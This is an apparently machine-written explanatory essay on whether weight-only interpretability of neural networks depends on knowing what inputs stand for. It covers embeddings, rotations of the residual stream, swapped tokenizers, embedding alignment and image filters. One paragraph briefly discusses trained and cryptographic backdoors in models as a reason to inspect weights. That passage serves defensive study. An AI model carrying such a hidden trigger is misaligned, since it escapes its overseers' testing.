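# Does weight-only analysis of neural networks depend on knowing their inputs? Embeddings, unembeddings and first-layer filters

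## What weight-only analysis is and where a network meets its inputs

Weight-only analysis means interpreting a trained neural network from its parameters, without running the network on inputs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. In most research on the insides of networks, researchers instead feed the network text or images, record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) and look for patterns in them. Papers on weight-only methods also use the terms "data-free", "zero-pass" and "input-independent".

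In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) take a single neuron in a language model and use only its weights to find the words it promotes, meaning the words whose scores go up when the neuron is active. This needs no forward pass (one run of the network on an input). But the result consists of words, which are also what a language model takes as input, so some input data may have come back in at the step that turned numbers into words. To tell whether it did, we need to know which parts of a network connect its numbers to words.

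### One word through a small language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, studies a transformer small enough to follow by hand. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. When text ends in ACETYLCHOLIN, for example, the model can supply the missing E, because its training text includes some academic paper titles in capitals.

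A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a lookup table that training the network does not change. The last token here is IN, whose number we call k. From here until the very end, the model works only with numbers and never receives the letters I and N.

The number k picks out row k of the embedding matrix, W_E, which has one row of 256 learned numbers for each of the 4,096 tokens. The model adds a second vector, p, for the token's position in the text:

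x = W_E[k] + p

(Most recent models encode position inside the attention step instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.) The vector x is the first state of the residual stream, a vector at each text position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

Next comes attention, which moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds at position i as

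Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O

where j runs over the current position and all earlier ones. Two further matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine the coefficients aᵢⱼ, that is, how much each position counts. W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from it. In a one-layer model this is the only step at which the earlier pieces of ACETYLCHOLIN can affect the prediction.

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out, and in the small model both have 256 entries. The neuron multiplies the stream by w_in, puts the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds its output vector in proportion:

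g(x · w_in) w_out

Finally, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the last state of the stream into 4,096 scores, called logits, one per token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the tokenizer turns the chosen token's number back into text.

Each part only adds to the stream, so the final scores are a sum of contributions that one can inspect separately. For ACETYLCHOLIN, the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding boosts "Mrs" most, attention boosts "ely" most, and the MLP boosts "ATION" most. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

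The same sum lets a researcher read a neuron without running the network. Multiplying w_out by W_U gives a list of 4,096 numbers, which are how far one unit of the neuron's activation would directly push each token's score up or down. This takes about a million multiplications and no text. To print the result as words, the researcher looks up the highest-scoring positions in the tokenizer's table. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls methods of this kind vocabulary projection. The best known is the logit lens, which uses a vector from the middle of an actual run.

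An image network has no tokenizer. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, cuts each picture into patches and uses a learned matrix to turn each patch directly into a vector (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026, *From Weights to Concepts*). The raw inputs are amounts of red, green and blue at known places, so researchers can show first-layer weights as small pictures. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a common practice.

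### Why researchers want to read weights

The most ambitious reason to analyze weights alone is to learn how a model behaves across all its possible inputs. The small model accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so there are 4,096 to the power 1,024 possible full-length inputs, a number with about 3,700 digits. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, but the model consists of only 2.9 million numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares studying the parameters to reverse engineering a computer program. A programmer can work out what the program does on a huge space of inputs because the code is a short description of its behavior. Olah argues that even realistic inputs vary in far too many ways to test, since any object can enter a photograph from any side, though he once leaned toward the view that only realistic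 inputs matter. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) draws a related distinction between explaining what a model did on one example and reasoning about the model in general. These arguments assume that somebody can understand the parameters, which Olah expects to be at least as hard as understanding a large program.

Another reason is distrust of datasets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Neuron 221 of the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs on Quora, to historical events (or perhaps just sentences that open with a date) on Wikipedia, and to characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern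 in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but the patterns changed with the dataset, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions, which don't correspond to any neuron, produced patterns about as often (27 of 33).

That is good evidence that a single dataset can mislead, but it doesn't show that weights would do better. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey, also warns that every dataset-based method depends on how varied the examples are and how good their labels are. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) raises similar doubts about sparse autoencoders, tools that researchers train on recorded activations to split those activations into more readable parts. It is unclear how much such tools depend on their training data and how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

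Weight-only analysis can also save compute. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that ordinary methods need a compute-heavy forward pass, and sometimes a backward pass, over many inputs. Projecting one neuron takes much less compute. The saving shrinks when one wants all the connections in a model. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote their small transformer in terms of virtual weights (the direct effect of one unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices along the path between them), its 2.9 million parameters became roughly 331 million.

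In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) want evidence that does not come from behavioral tests. Someone may have trained a backdoor into a model, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behavior. More testing would not help with the cryptographic backdoors described in work they cite, because no efficient procedure can set them off. But whatever produces the behavior must be somewhere in the weights. They have tried their weight reader only on toy transformers of about 2,000 parameters, so they have not yet shown that this approach works on models of realistic size.

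### Four things an analysis may do without

The phrase "data-free" can mean several things, and a method may earn it in one sense while failing in another. An analysis may do without:

- forward passes. Dar and colleagues read the parameters of the language model GPT-2 by multiplying them with its embedding matrix, with no run of the model.
- a dataset, including one that somebody used earlier to build the analyst's tools. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the secret labeling rule of a small image classifier without its original dataset.
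- input statistics, meaning knowledge of how often inputs, and combinations of them, occur. The product of w_out and W_U comes out the same whether the analyst thinks IN is common or rare.
- input labels, meaning knowledge of which word, pixel or concept each input or output number stands for. WeightWatcher, a tool that *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes, predicts trends in how well networks generalize from the spectra of their weight matrices (roughly, how strongly each matrix stretches different directions), and for that it makes no difference what any input stands for.

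In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) present WeightLens, a method that they say removes the need for datasets. It multiplies weights to find tokens that might activate a given unit, then runs those tokens through the model and keeps only the ones that do activate it. The units belong to transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active replacements for a model's own layers, trained on activations recorded while the model processed text. So the analyst needs no dataset at the time of analysis, but the method still depends on the text used earlier to train the transcoders and on forward passes through the model.

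The neuron analysis by Avrahamy and colleagues uses data in only some of its steps. Their algorithm breaks a neuron's weights into simpler directions, each tied to a small group of tokens, without any forward passes. To describe each direction in plain language, they gave a language model the direction's top 50 tokens and the passages that matched it best in a sample of 2 million tokens of text. They used the same sample to check whether the directions agree with what the neuron does. The descriptions therefore depend on data, but the directions do not, because the sample was used only to check them.

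Every trained weight depends causally on the training data, so no analysis of trained weights is independent of data in that sense. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the simplest case in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If a transformer consists only of W_E and W_U, training can at best make their product approximate how likely each token is to follow each other token, so the weights roughly summarize the training text. If that counted as using input data, weight-only analysis would be impossible by definition. The useful question is what an analyst must know or have besides the weights.

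### Whether the mapping belongs to the weights

On one view, the mapping between tokens and vectors is part of the weights, so an analysis that uses it is still weight-only. Dar and colleagues work from this view when they call their framework input-independent. W_E and W_U are learned parameters, and in Anthropic's small model W_E alone holds more than a third of all the parameters, so it would be strange to exclude them from an analysis of the weights. Multiplying by W_U is also part of the model's own computation, since the model applies W_U to whatever the neuron has added to the stream. In larger models, later layers also respond to the neuron and a normalization step rescales the stream before W_U is applied, so the product captures only the neuron's direct effect, up to a scaling, but it does so for any input. Supporters of this view can add that most of the reasons for reading weights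 still apply, because a researcher can know that row k stands for IN without picking a dataset, running forward passes or limiting the result to some inputs.

On the other view, the mapping brings back the link to inputs that the analysis was meant to avoid. The main premise comes from Olah's essay, which argues that a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are, and that a weight likewise means nothing until one understands the activations at both of its ends. Some simple transformers without MLPs avoid this problem because every operation in them can be described in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, which people generally understand already. Voss and colleagues make the same point about image networks, where researchers have to find out what the neurons on either side of a hidden-layer weight represent before they can make sense of the weight. *Individual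 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and explains a single weight by the inputs on which it has a measurable effect on the output.

Olah and Voss both practice weight-only analysis, and none of these three works attacks it. The objection extends the works' premise that a weight gets its meaning from what it connects. If that is true, a reading of the weights that ends in words got its meaning from those words. The procedure can fairly be described as "without inputs", but it is doubtful that the result is independent of them.

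Both sides can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about the last step, looking up which token each score belongs to. W_U produces 4,096 scores in a fixed order, but nothing in the matrix identifies a given column as E. That pairing is in the tokenizer, a table that normally comes with the weights but is not changed by training the network. If the tokenizer counts as part of the model, the analyst has used nothing from outside it. Without the table, though, the same analyst could report only that the neuron raises, say, scores 212 and 3,040. The 256 coordinates of the residual stream would not supply the missing names either, because they have no fixed meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating them all, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to them, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

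## Why vectors inside a network carry no labels of their own

The argument that weight-only analysis depends on a known mapping has two steps. First, rotating the residual stream along with the matrices that read from and write to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the coordinates of an inner vector mean nothing until the vector is compared with something fixed, such as W_E or W_U. Second, two entries in the tokenizer can be swapped without changing the weights, so W_E and W_U don't determine which words the vectors stand for either. A model with three tokens and a two-dimensional stream can illustrate both steps.

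### Rotating the residual stream

Let token 1 be "cat", token 2 "dog" and token 3 "purrs". The model has one neuron and no attention, positions or normalization. The neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. To keep the example small, W_U uses the same three vectors as W_E, so a token's score is the dot product of the stream with that token's vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates).

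The rotation sends each vector (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). It turns every vector by about 53 degrees without changing its length.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1, "cat" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Token 2, "dog" | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Token 3, "purrs" | (−5, −5) | (1, −7) |
| Neuron's input weights, w_in | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Neuron's output weights, w_out | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −1.4) |

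Before the rotation, the neuron gets 5 from "cat", 0 from "dog" and −5 from "purrs", so only "cat" activates it. The neuron then adds 5 × (−1, −1) to the stream, which moves from (5, 0) to (0, −5). "Cat" now scores 0, "dog" −25 and "purrs" 25, so the model predicts "purrs" after "cat".

After the rotation, the neuron gets 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 from "cat", which is 5 again. The stream moves from (3, 4) to (4, −3), and the scores are again 0, −25 and 25. The two models give the same output for every input. But someone who had seen only the first version might have decided that its first coordinate measures how much the input is about cats, and no coordinate in the second version does that.

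Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove the general version. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning that multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ puts every vector back where it was. (This covers reflections as well as rotations.) Write W_in for any matrix that reads from the stream and W_out for any matrix that writes to it. Then the following replacements leave the model's output unchanged:

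W_E → W_E Q

W_in → Qᵀ W_in

W_out → W_out Q

W_U → Qᵀ W_U

In the proof, the stream starts as xQ instead of x. With RMSNorm in its plainest form, normalization only divides a vector by its overall size, which Q does not change. A matrix that reads from the stream computes (xQ)(QᵀW_in) = xW_in, so the attention heads and neurons receive the same numbers as before. What they write back is multiplied by Q, so the stream is still the old stream times Q. At the end, (xQ)(QᵀW_U) = xW_U, so the scores are the same.

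This works in real models too. Ashkboos and colleagues compress models by rotating the stream so that the coordinates that vary least come last, then deleting those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA-2 model while keeping 99% of its performance on their tests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to every matrix of a 200-million-parameter model. The model's loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by less than retraining the model from a different random start would.

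An analyst cannot use w_out alone to answer questions about words, such as which ones the neuron promotes, because a suitable rotation can turn (−1, −1) into any other vector of the same length. The product of w_out and W_U, however, stays the same, with values −5, −5 and 10 in both versions of the small model. Multiplying by W_U (or W_E) is therefore a good response to the rotation argument, and in a sense the argument explains why so many weight-only methods include that step.

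Rotation also preserves the dot product of any two vectors in the stream, so tokens are not the only fixed reference. In the example, w_in and w_out have a dot product of −1 before and after the rotation. In a larger model, the same holds for the output weights of one neuron and the input weights of a later one. Their dot product is a virtual weight, which can be computed without W_E or W_U. An analyst without any token vectors could therefore still draw a complete but unlabeled diagram of how strongly each neuron directly affects each later neuron.

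*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing what can be learned from a model's inner weights without the embeddings that match them. In its setup, a user computes the embeddings at home and sends them to a company's server, which runs the rest of the model. The server can often guess the words by finding the nearest vectors in the public embedding table. With GPT-2 and Llama models fine-tuned on medical papers, the right token was among the ten nearest more than 35% of the time. When the user secretly rotated the embeddings and gave the server correspondingly rotated weights, the figure fell to at most 1.3%, although the server still had all the inner weights and could run its part of the model. The paper does not claim that the words are impossible to recover, since the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them and the repetition of tokens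 all remain visible.

### Axes that a rotation cannot move

The firmest limit on the freedom to rotate concerns neurons. Suppose that two neurons receive 5 and −5. ReLU turns (5, −5) into (5, 0). If one first rotates the pair as in the example, it becomes (7, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (5, −5) instead of (5, 0). ReLU acts on each number separately, so rotating its inputs can change the result. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that with ReLU, one can only reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive amount, undoing these changes in the next matrix.

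Researchers can therefore identify the same neuron in every rotated copy of a model, which they cannot do with a coordinate of the stream. But they still cannot tell what a neuron responds to from its place in the list.

Normalization also restricts rotation, at least in models as developers store them. Older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average, but it usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if each coordinate must keep a separate gain and the gains distinguish the coordinates, the only permitted changes are reordering the coordinates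 and flipping their signs. In a two-dimensional stream, that leaves eight arrangements. LayerNorm models also permit reordering, but the signs can be flipped only together. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the scores changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted changes in seven other models moved the scores by about a ten-thousandth at most.

This restriction is not very serious, because it depends on how one writes the model down. Each gain multiplies a coordinate just before the next matrix is applied, so one can build the gains into that matrix and delete them from the normalization step. Ashkboos and colleagues do this, and also build LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the neighboring matrices. The model still computes the same function, and one can again rotate the vectors freely.

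Training can also make some axes special. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2023, about 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Changing the normalization step to one that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. The main suspected cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each parameter separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why with a thought experiment. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

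Some axes in real models are special, but finding that coordinate 138 takes very large values, for example, doesn't reveal which words are involved. Coordinates also don't match from one model to the next. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m that differed only in their random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy did worse on another than guessing the average. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder worked nearly as well as on its own model. The fitted rotations were about as far from no rotation as random ones would be. A random reordering of the axes would be about as far away, so the distance alone doesn't prove that the axes have blended. McCann fitted the rotation using activations that the copies had computed on a batch of text, so the text served as the common reference.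 A shared vocabulary can also serve as the reference, as when Dar and colleagues matched the parameters of separately trained BERT models.

### Swapping two tokens

If we swap the first two entries in the small model's tokenizer table, token 1 becomes "dog" and token 2 becomes "cat", while all the weights stay the same. The neuron that used to respond to "cat" still responds to the vector (5, 0) and still raises the score of token 3. But text containing "dog" now activates it, so the model predicts that dogs purr.

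Even an analyst who has W_E and W_U needs at least one fact from outside the weights to say what a neuron responds to. Suppose two networks have identical weights but their inputs stand for different things, so that a given neuron responds to cats in only one of them. Any procedure that uses only the weights must return the same description of that neuron for both networks. If it returns "this neuron responds to cats", the description is false for one of them.

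A model with 4,096 tokens, like Anthropic's small one, has 4,096! possible assignments of tokens to rows, a number with about 13,000 digits. The weights are compatible with every assignment in that the network would still run, though nearly all of them would make it produce gibberish. The tokenizer's table specifies which assignment the model uses.

Rotation leaves a vector's coordinates without meaning of their own, but we can still use the learned matrices W_E and W_U to relate the vector to numbered tokens. Relabelling also removes the tokens' names, which we can't recover from any learned matrix.

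### Variables without names

In his 2022 essay, Olah extends the comparison of parameters with a computer program to the rest of the network. The architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the program, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction in the residual stream to a variable. People who reverse engineer a compiled program don't have the original variable names, so they have to decide which parts of memory form one variable, and then what each variable represents.

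Rotation makes the first of these tasks hard because nothing in the stream marks where one variable ends and the next begins. Olah expects some activation functions to help. A function like ReLU works on single neurons, which encourages a network to use each neuron for one thing, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. He adds that many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

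We need labels to say what each variable represents. Olah's problem doesn't arise for the attention-only transformers because people understand their inputs and outputs. We can describe these models entirely in those terms, just as we can describe a function by its arguments and return value without mentioning any variable in between. So the models that are easiest to read from their weights also show most clearly that the reading depends on knowing the inputs. The description is entirely about tokens, and if someone had swapped "cat" and "dog" in the table, every statement that mentions either word would be wrong.

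The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the labels are lost. Olah remarks that the meaning of variables ultimately comes from how the program uses them. A reverse engineer who finds a variable that increases by one every second and returns to zero after reaching 59 will call it "seconds" without having seen the source code. If tokens are used in equally distinctive ways, an analyst might work out their names from the weights.

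### When the structure allows several labellings

An English speaker who saw that token 1 leads to "purrs" would suspect that token 1 was "cat" and that the swapped tokenizer's table was wrong.

How far this can go is easiest to see in a model whose task we understand completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it adds them and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Its tokens are the numbers 0 to 112 and an equals sign. The researchers worked out how it does this. W_E places each number a on several circles, by storing

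cos(2πfa/113) and sin(2πfa/113)

for a few whole numbers f, called frequencies. The later parts of the model use these frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. From the positions of a and b on each circle, the attention and MLP layers compute the position of a + b. The score of each possible answer c is then approximately a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113)

and all of these reach their maximum together only when c is the correct answer. Scores built from this formula account for 95% of the variation in the real ones. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the model did no better than chance.

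Suppose someone shuffles the names of the 113 number tokens and keeps the order secret. There are 113! possible orders, a number with 185 digits. An analyst who has the weights can still work out the model's output for each of the 12,769 pairs of tokens, and the resulting table rules out nearly all the orders. The token that leaves every other token unchanged when added to it must be 0. If the analyst knew which token was 1, the rest would follow, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, and so on.

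But the table does not show which token is 1. Take any k from 1 to 112 and relabel every number a as ka modulo 113. Because

ka + kb = k(a + b)

every correct sum remains correct. With k = 2, for instance, 3 + 4 = 7 turns into 6 + 8 = 14. Each choice of k gives a labelling under which the network adds perfectly. These are also the only ones, since the name given to 1 determines all the others. What the model does therefore narrows the possibilities from 113! to 112, and no amount of further testing would narrow them more.

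Like the network's behavior, the frequencies in its weights do not reveal the correct labels. Under the true names, the frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If every a is relabelled as 14a, the same weights have frequencies 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54, which look, if anything, more natural. To choose between the lists, the analyst would have to know which one to expect, and nothing about addition favors either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks like this one use between three and eight frequencies, and that other architectures use very different numbers. Even an analyst who had the right list would be left with two possible labellings, because a and −a give the same frequencies.

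The analyst also knew from the start that the task was addition, which is a lot of outside knowledge. The table of pairs shows that some token behaves as 0 does in arithmetic, but only someone who already knows arithmetic would know to call it "0".

### Recovering the names of real words

English is much less symmetrical than addition. It is hard to imagine renaming all its words while keeping every pattern of use intact. A model trained on English should therefore contain enough structure to tell nearly all its tokens apart, though close pairs such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are likely exceptions. An analyst would still have to work out which word each pattern of use belongs to.

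The most obvious clue would be how common a token is, and trained weights do contain that information. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) finds that one direction shared by all the vectors in W_U tracks the average probability a model gives each token, and that models learn the token frequencies of their training text very early. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that rarer tokens tend to have embeddings whose numbers are more spread out, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between this spread and how often the token occurs in a large collection of web text. For a quantity computed from the weights of one attention head, the correlation with frequency is −0.68, but for another head it is only −0.31.

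These facts about the input data come from the weights, but the analyst has to know how to read them, and the direction of the effect is not always the same. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens have shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that, early in the training of the language model OLMo-1B, the vectors in W_U get longer as tokens get more frequent, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and then get shorter. The lengths in the separate input table had hardly changed from their starting values.

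A correlation of −0.63 is also too weak to identify individual words. It would separate common tokens from rare ones, much as counting letters does in a simple cipher. To use those counts, a codebreaker needs to know that E is the most common letter in English. The analyst likewise needs a table of English word frequencies, which somebody has to make from labelled text. Without that table, the analyst learns only that token 17 is common.

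Research on translation provides much stronger evidence. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) started with two sets of word vectors, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in another language, with no dictionary or translated text to connect them. They looked for a rotation that would align the two sets. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to tell the rotated foreign vectors from the English ones, and adjusted the rotation until the discriminator could no longer do so. They then paired frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbors, calculated the rotation that best fitted those pairs, and used it to translate all the words.

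From Spanish to English, the method's first choice was a correct translation for 83.3% of the test words, about as accurate as a method that started from a dictionary of 5,000 words. The calculation doesn't use spelling, so if the Spanish words were replaced with numbers, the method would still find the correct English translation for most of the common ones. So when only one language's labels are missing, they can be recovered from the structure of the learned vectors alone.

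The method still needs the English word for each English vector, and someone had to train those vectors on a large English text. It also uses information about which words are most frequent in each language, which Conneau and colleagues took from the texts. It works best when the two texts resemble each other. Accuracy from English to Chinese was 32.5%. Even matching English vectors with other English vectors was harder when one set came from Wikipedia and the other from news reports.

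The choice of training algorithm may also matter a great deal. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, ran the software of Conneau and colleagues on English vectors from five training algorithms. The software matched at least 99% of the test words when the same algorithm had produced both sets from separate samples of Wikipedia, but none when the algorithms differed. With 5,000 known word pairs to start from, a simple linear map matched 97% or more, so the sets did share a structure that the software had failed to find. These results are hard to reconcile with the success that Conneau and colleagues had reported on English vectors from different algorithms. At the least, matching vectors without any known labels seems fragile.

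Later work overcame some of this fragility. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which translates between models that turn whole passages of text into single vectors. From a million vectors produced by an unknown model and a million produced by a known one, computed from different passages, it learns to convert the first kind into the second. For many pairs of models with different architectures, the converted vector was closer to the right target than to any of 8,191 others more than 90% of the time. With some pairs, another program could reconstruct enough from the converted vectors to reveal something about up to 80% of a set of company emails.

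Jha and colleagues explicitly assume that they can run a second model on any text they like and that they know the hidden documents are text in, say, English. So here too the labels come from a labelled model. The method also needs many vectors. With 50,000 vectors from the unknown model instead of a million, it still picked the right target 81% of the time, but with 10,000 it did so only 1% of the time, and the embedding matrix of Anthropic's small model has only 4,096 rows. The vectors in these experiments were also activations that the unknown model had computed from real documents, so vec2vec doesn't yet show that one could name the rows of an unlabelled W_E.

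Having a labelled relative of the model doesn't guarantee that the labels can be recovered either. In the privacy experiment of Yukhimchuk and colleagues, the server had the public, labelled model that the user had trained further and secretly rotated. The researchers tried to undo the rotation by aligning the two sets of weights, but their strongest attack of this kind recovered tokens at close to the rate of random guessing. However, they had designed the system to prevent this, and somebody may find a better attack.

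Every success with real words thus relied on a second source that already connected words with numbers: a frequency table, a set of English word vectors or a model that accepts English text. This dependence is weaker than the swapped tokenizer suggests, because a researcher who lost a model's tokenizer might well be able to rebuild much of it with the help of another English model. The reading of the weights would then depend on the other model's table instead of the original, and on the assumption that both models had learned from similar text. Without any such source, an analyst of the three-token model could report that token 1 activates a neuron, that this neuron raises the score of token 3, and that token 2 has no such effect. On some theories of what gives a representation its content, that pattern is already part of what "cat" means, but it does not include the word itself.

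## Reading first-layer filters in image networks

An image network's inputs are color intensities at known positions, so one can display its first-layer weights as pictures, which are much easier to take in than a list of tokens.

### From weights to a picture

A first-layer neuron that covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 input weights, which together are called a filter or kernel. Each weight applies to one color value of one pixel, so the filter can be drawn as an image the size of the patch. Each pixel's three weights set its amounts of red, green and blue, rescaled so that three zero weights give medium gray.

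The picture also shows what the neuron responds to most, because among patches whose vectors have the same length, the weighted sum is largest for the one proportional to the weights. So a filter that looks like a bright stripe beside a dark one responds most to that pattern.

The best-known pictures of this kind are in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). The network, later named AlexNet, was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters of size 11 × 11 × 3, which hold about 35,000 of its 60 million weights. Many filters show stripes and edges of various widths and angles, and others show colored blobs.

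Krizhevsky and colleagues had to split the network across two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. Each processor held 48 of the first-layer filters. The filters on one processor came out mostly colorless, and those on the other came out mostly colored. This happened in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, so the network's wiring and the photographs both helped shape the filters.

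Drawing a first-layer filter correctly requires knowing the order of the pixels and the color channels. OpenCV, a common image library, stores the blue channel first. If a network was trained on images in that order, someone who assumed that red came first would draw an orange blob with the right shape but in sky blue. Reading a language model's embeddings with a tokenizer whose entries are swapped causes the same kind of error.

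One also has to know what happened to the images before they reached the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted from each pixel its average value over the training images. If x is the image, m the average image and w the filter, then

w · (x − m) = w · x − w · m

Subtracting the average brightness from the input only adds a constant to the neuron's sum, so the picture of w is still right. But an input of zero now means average brightness instead of black, and that average comes from a dataset.

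Another kind of preprocessing, whitening, can make the picture misleading. It multiplies the image by a matrix M that removes the correlations between pixels and makes all directions vary equally. The neuron then computes

w · (Mx) = (Mᵀw) · x

so the filter that applies to the original image is Mᵀw. Take two neighboring pixels with a correlation of about 0.98. A suitable M has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). If w is (1, 0), the neuron seems to look only at the first pixel. But Mᵀw is (5, −4), so it really responds to the contrast between the two. An analyst who had the weights but not M would misread the neuron, and M itself comes from the statistics of the training images.

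### Shuffling the pixels

If we shuffled the pixels of every training and test image using the same random permutation, people could no longer recognize anything in the images. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron receives every pixel, would still learn just as well.

A shuffle P preserves dot products, as a rotation does, so a neuron's sum does not change if we shuffle its weights in the same way as the image:

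(Pw) · (Px) = w · x

If one network starts with weights w and trains on normal images, and another starts with weights Pw and trains on the same images with their pixels shuffled by P, both compute the same sums and make the same errors at the first step. Training changes each weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, so the changes are also the same, but in shuffled positions. The second network's filters therefore remain shuffled copies of the first network's filters throughout training. Since the starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, Pw is as likely a start as w. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove this for the usual training algorithms, including Adam.

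A vertical edge filter of 3 by 3 pixels might look like this before and after a shuffle:

```
+1   0  -1          +1  -1   0
+1   0  -1           0  +1  +1
+1   0  -1          -1   0  -1
```

The neuron with the right-hand weights gives the same output on a shuffled image as the original neuron gives on the normal image. Its filter looks like noise, and nobody would spot an edge in it at the size of a real image. Someone who has the list of where each pixel went can put the weights back and see the edge again.

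*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) measured the effect on accuracy using three small-image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles).

| | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
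| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

The fully connected network did equally well on both kinds of images, as expected from the proof. So an analyst could not tell from its accuracy or its weights which pixel belongs in the top left corner.

### How convolution builds in the grid

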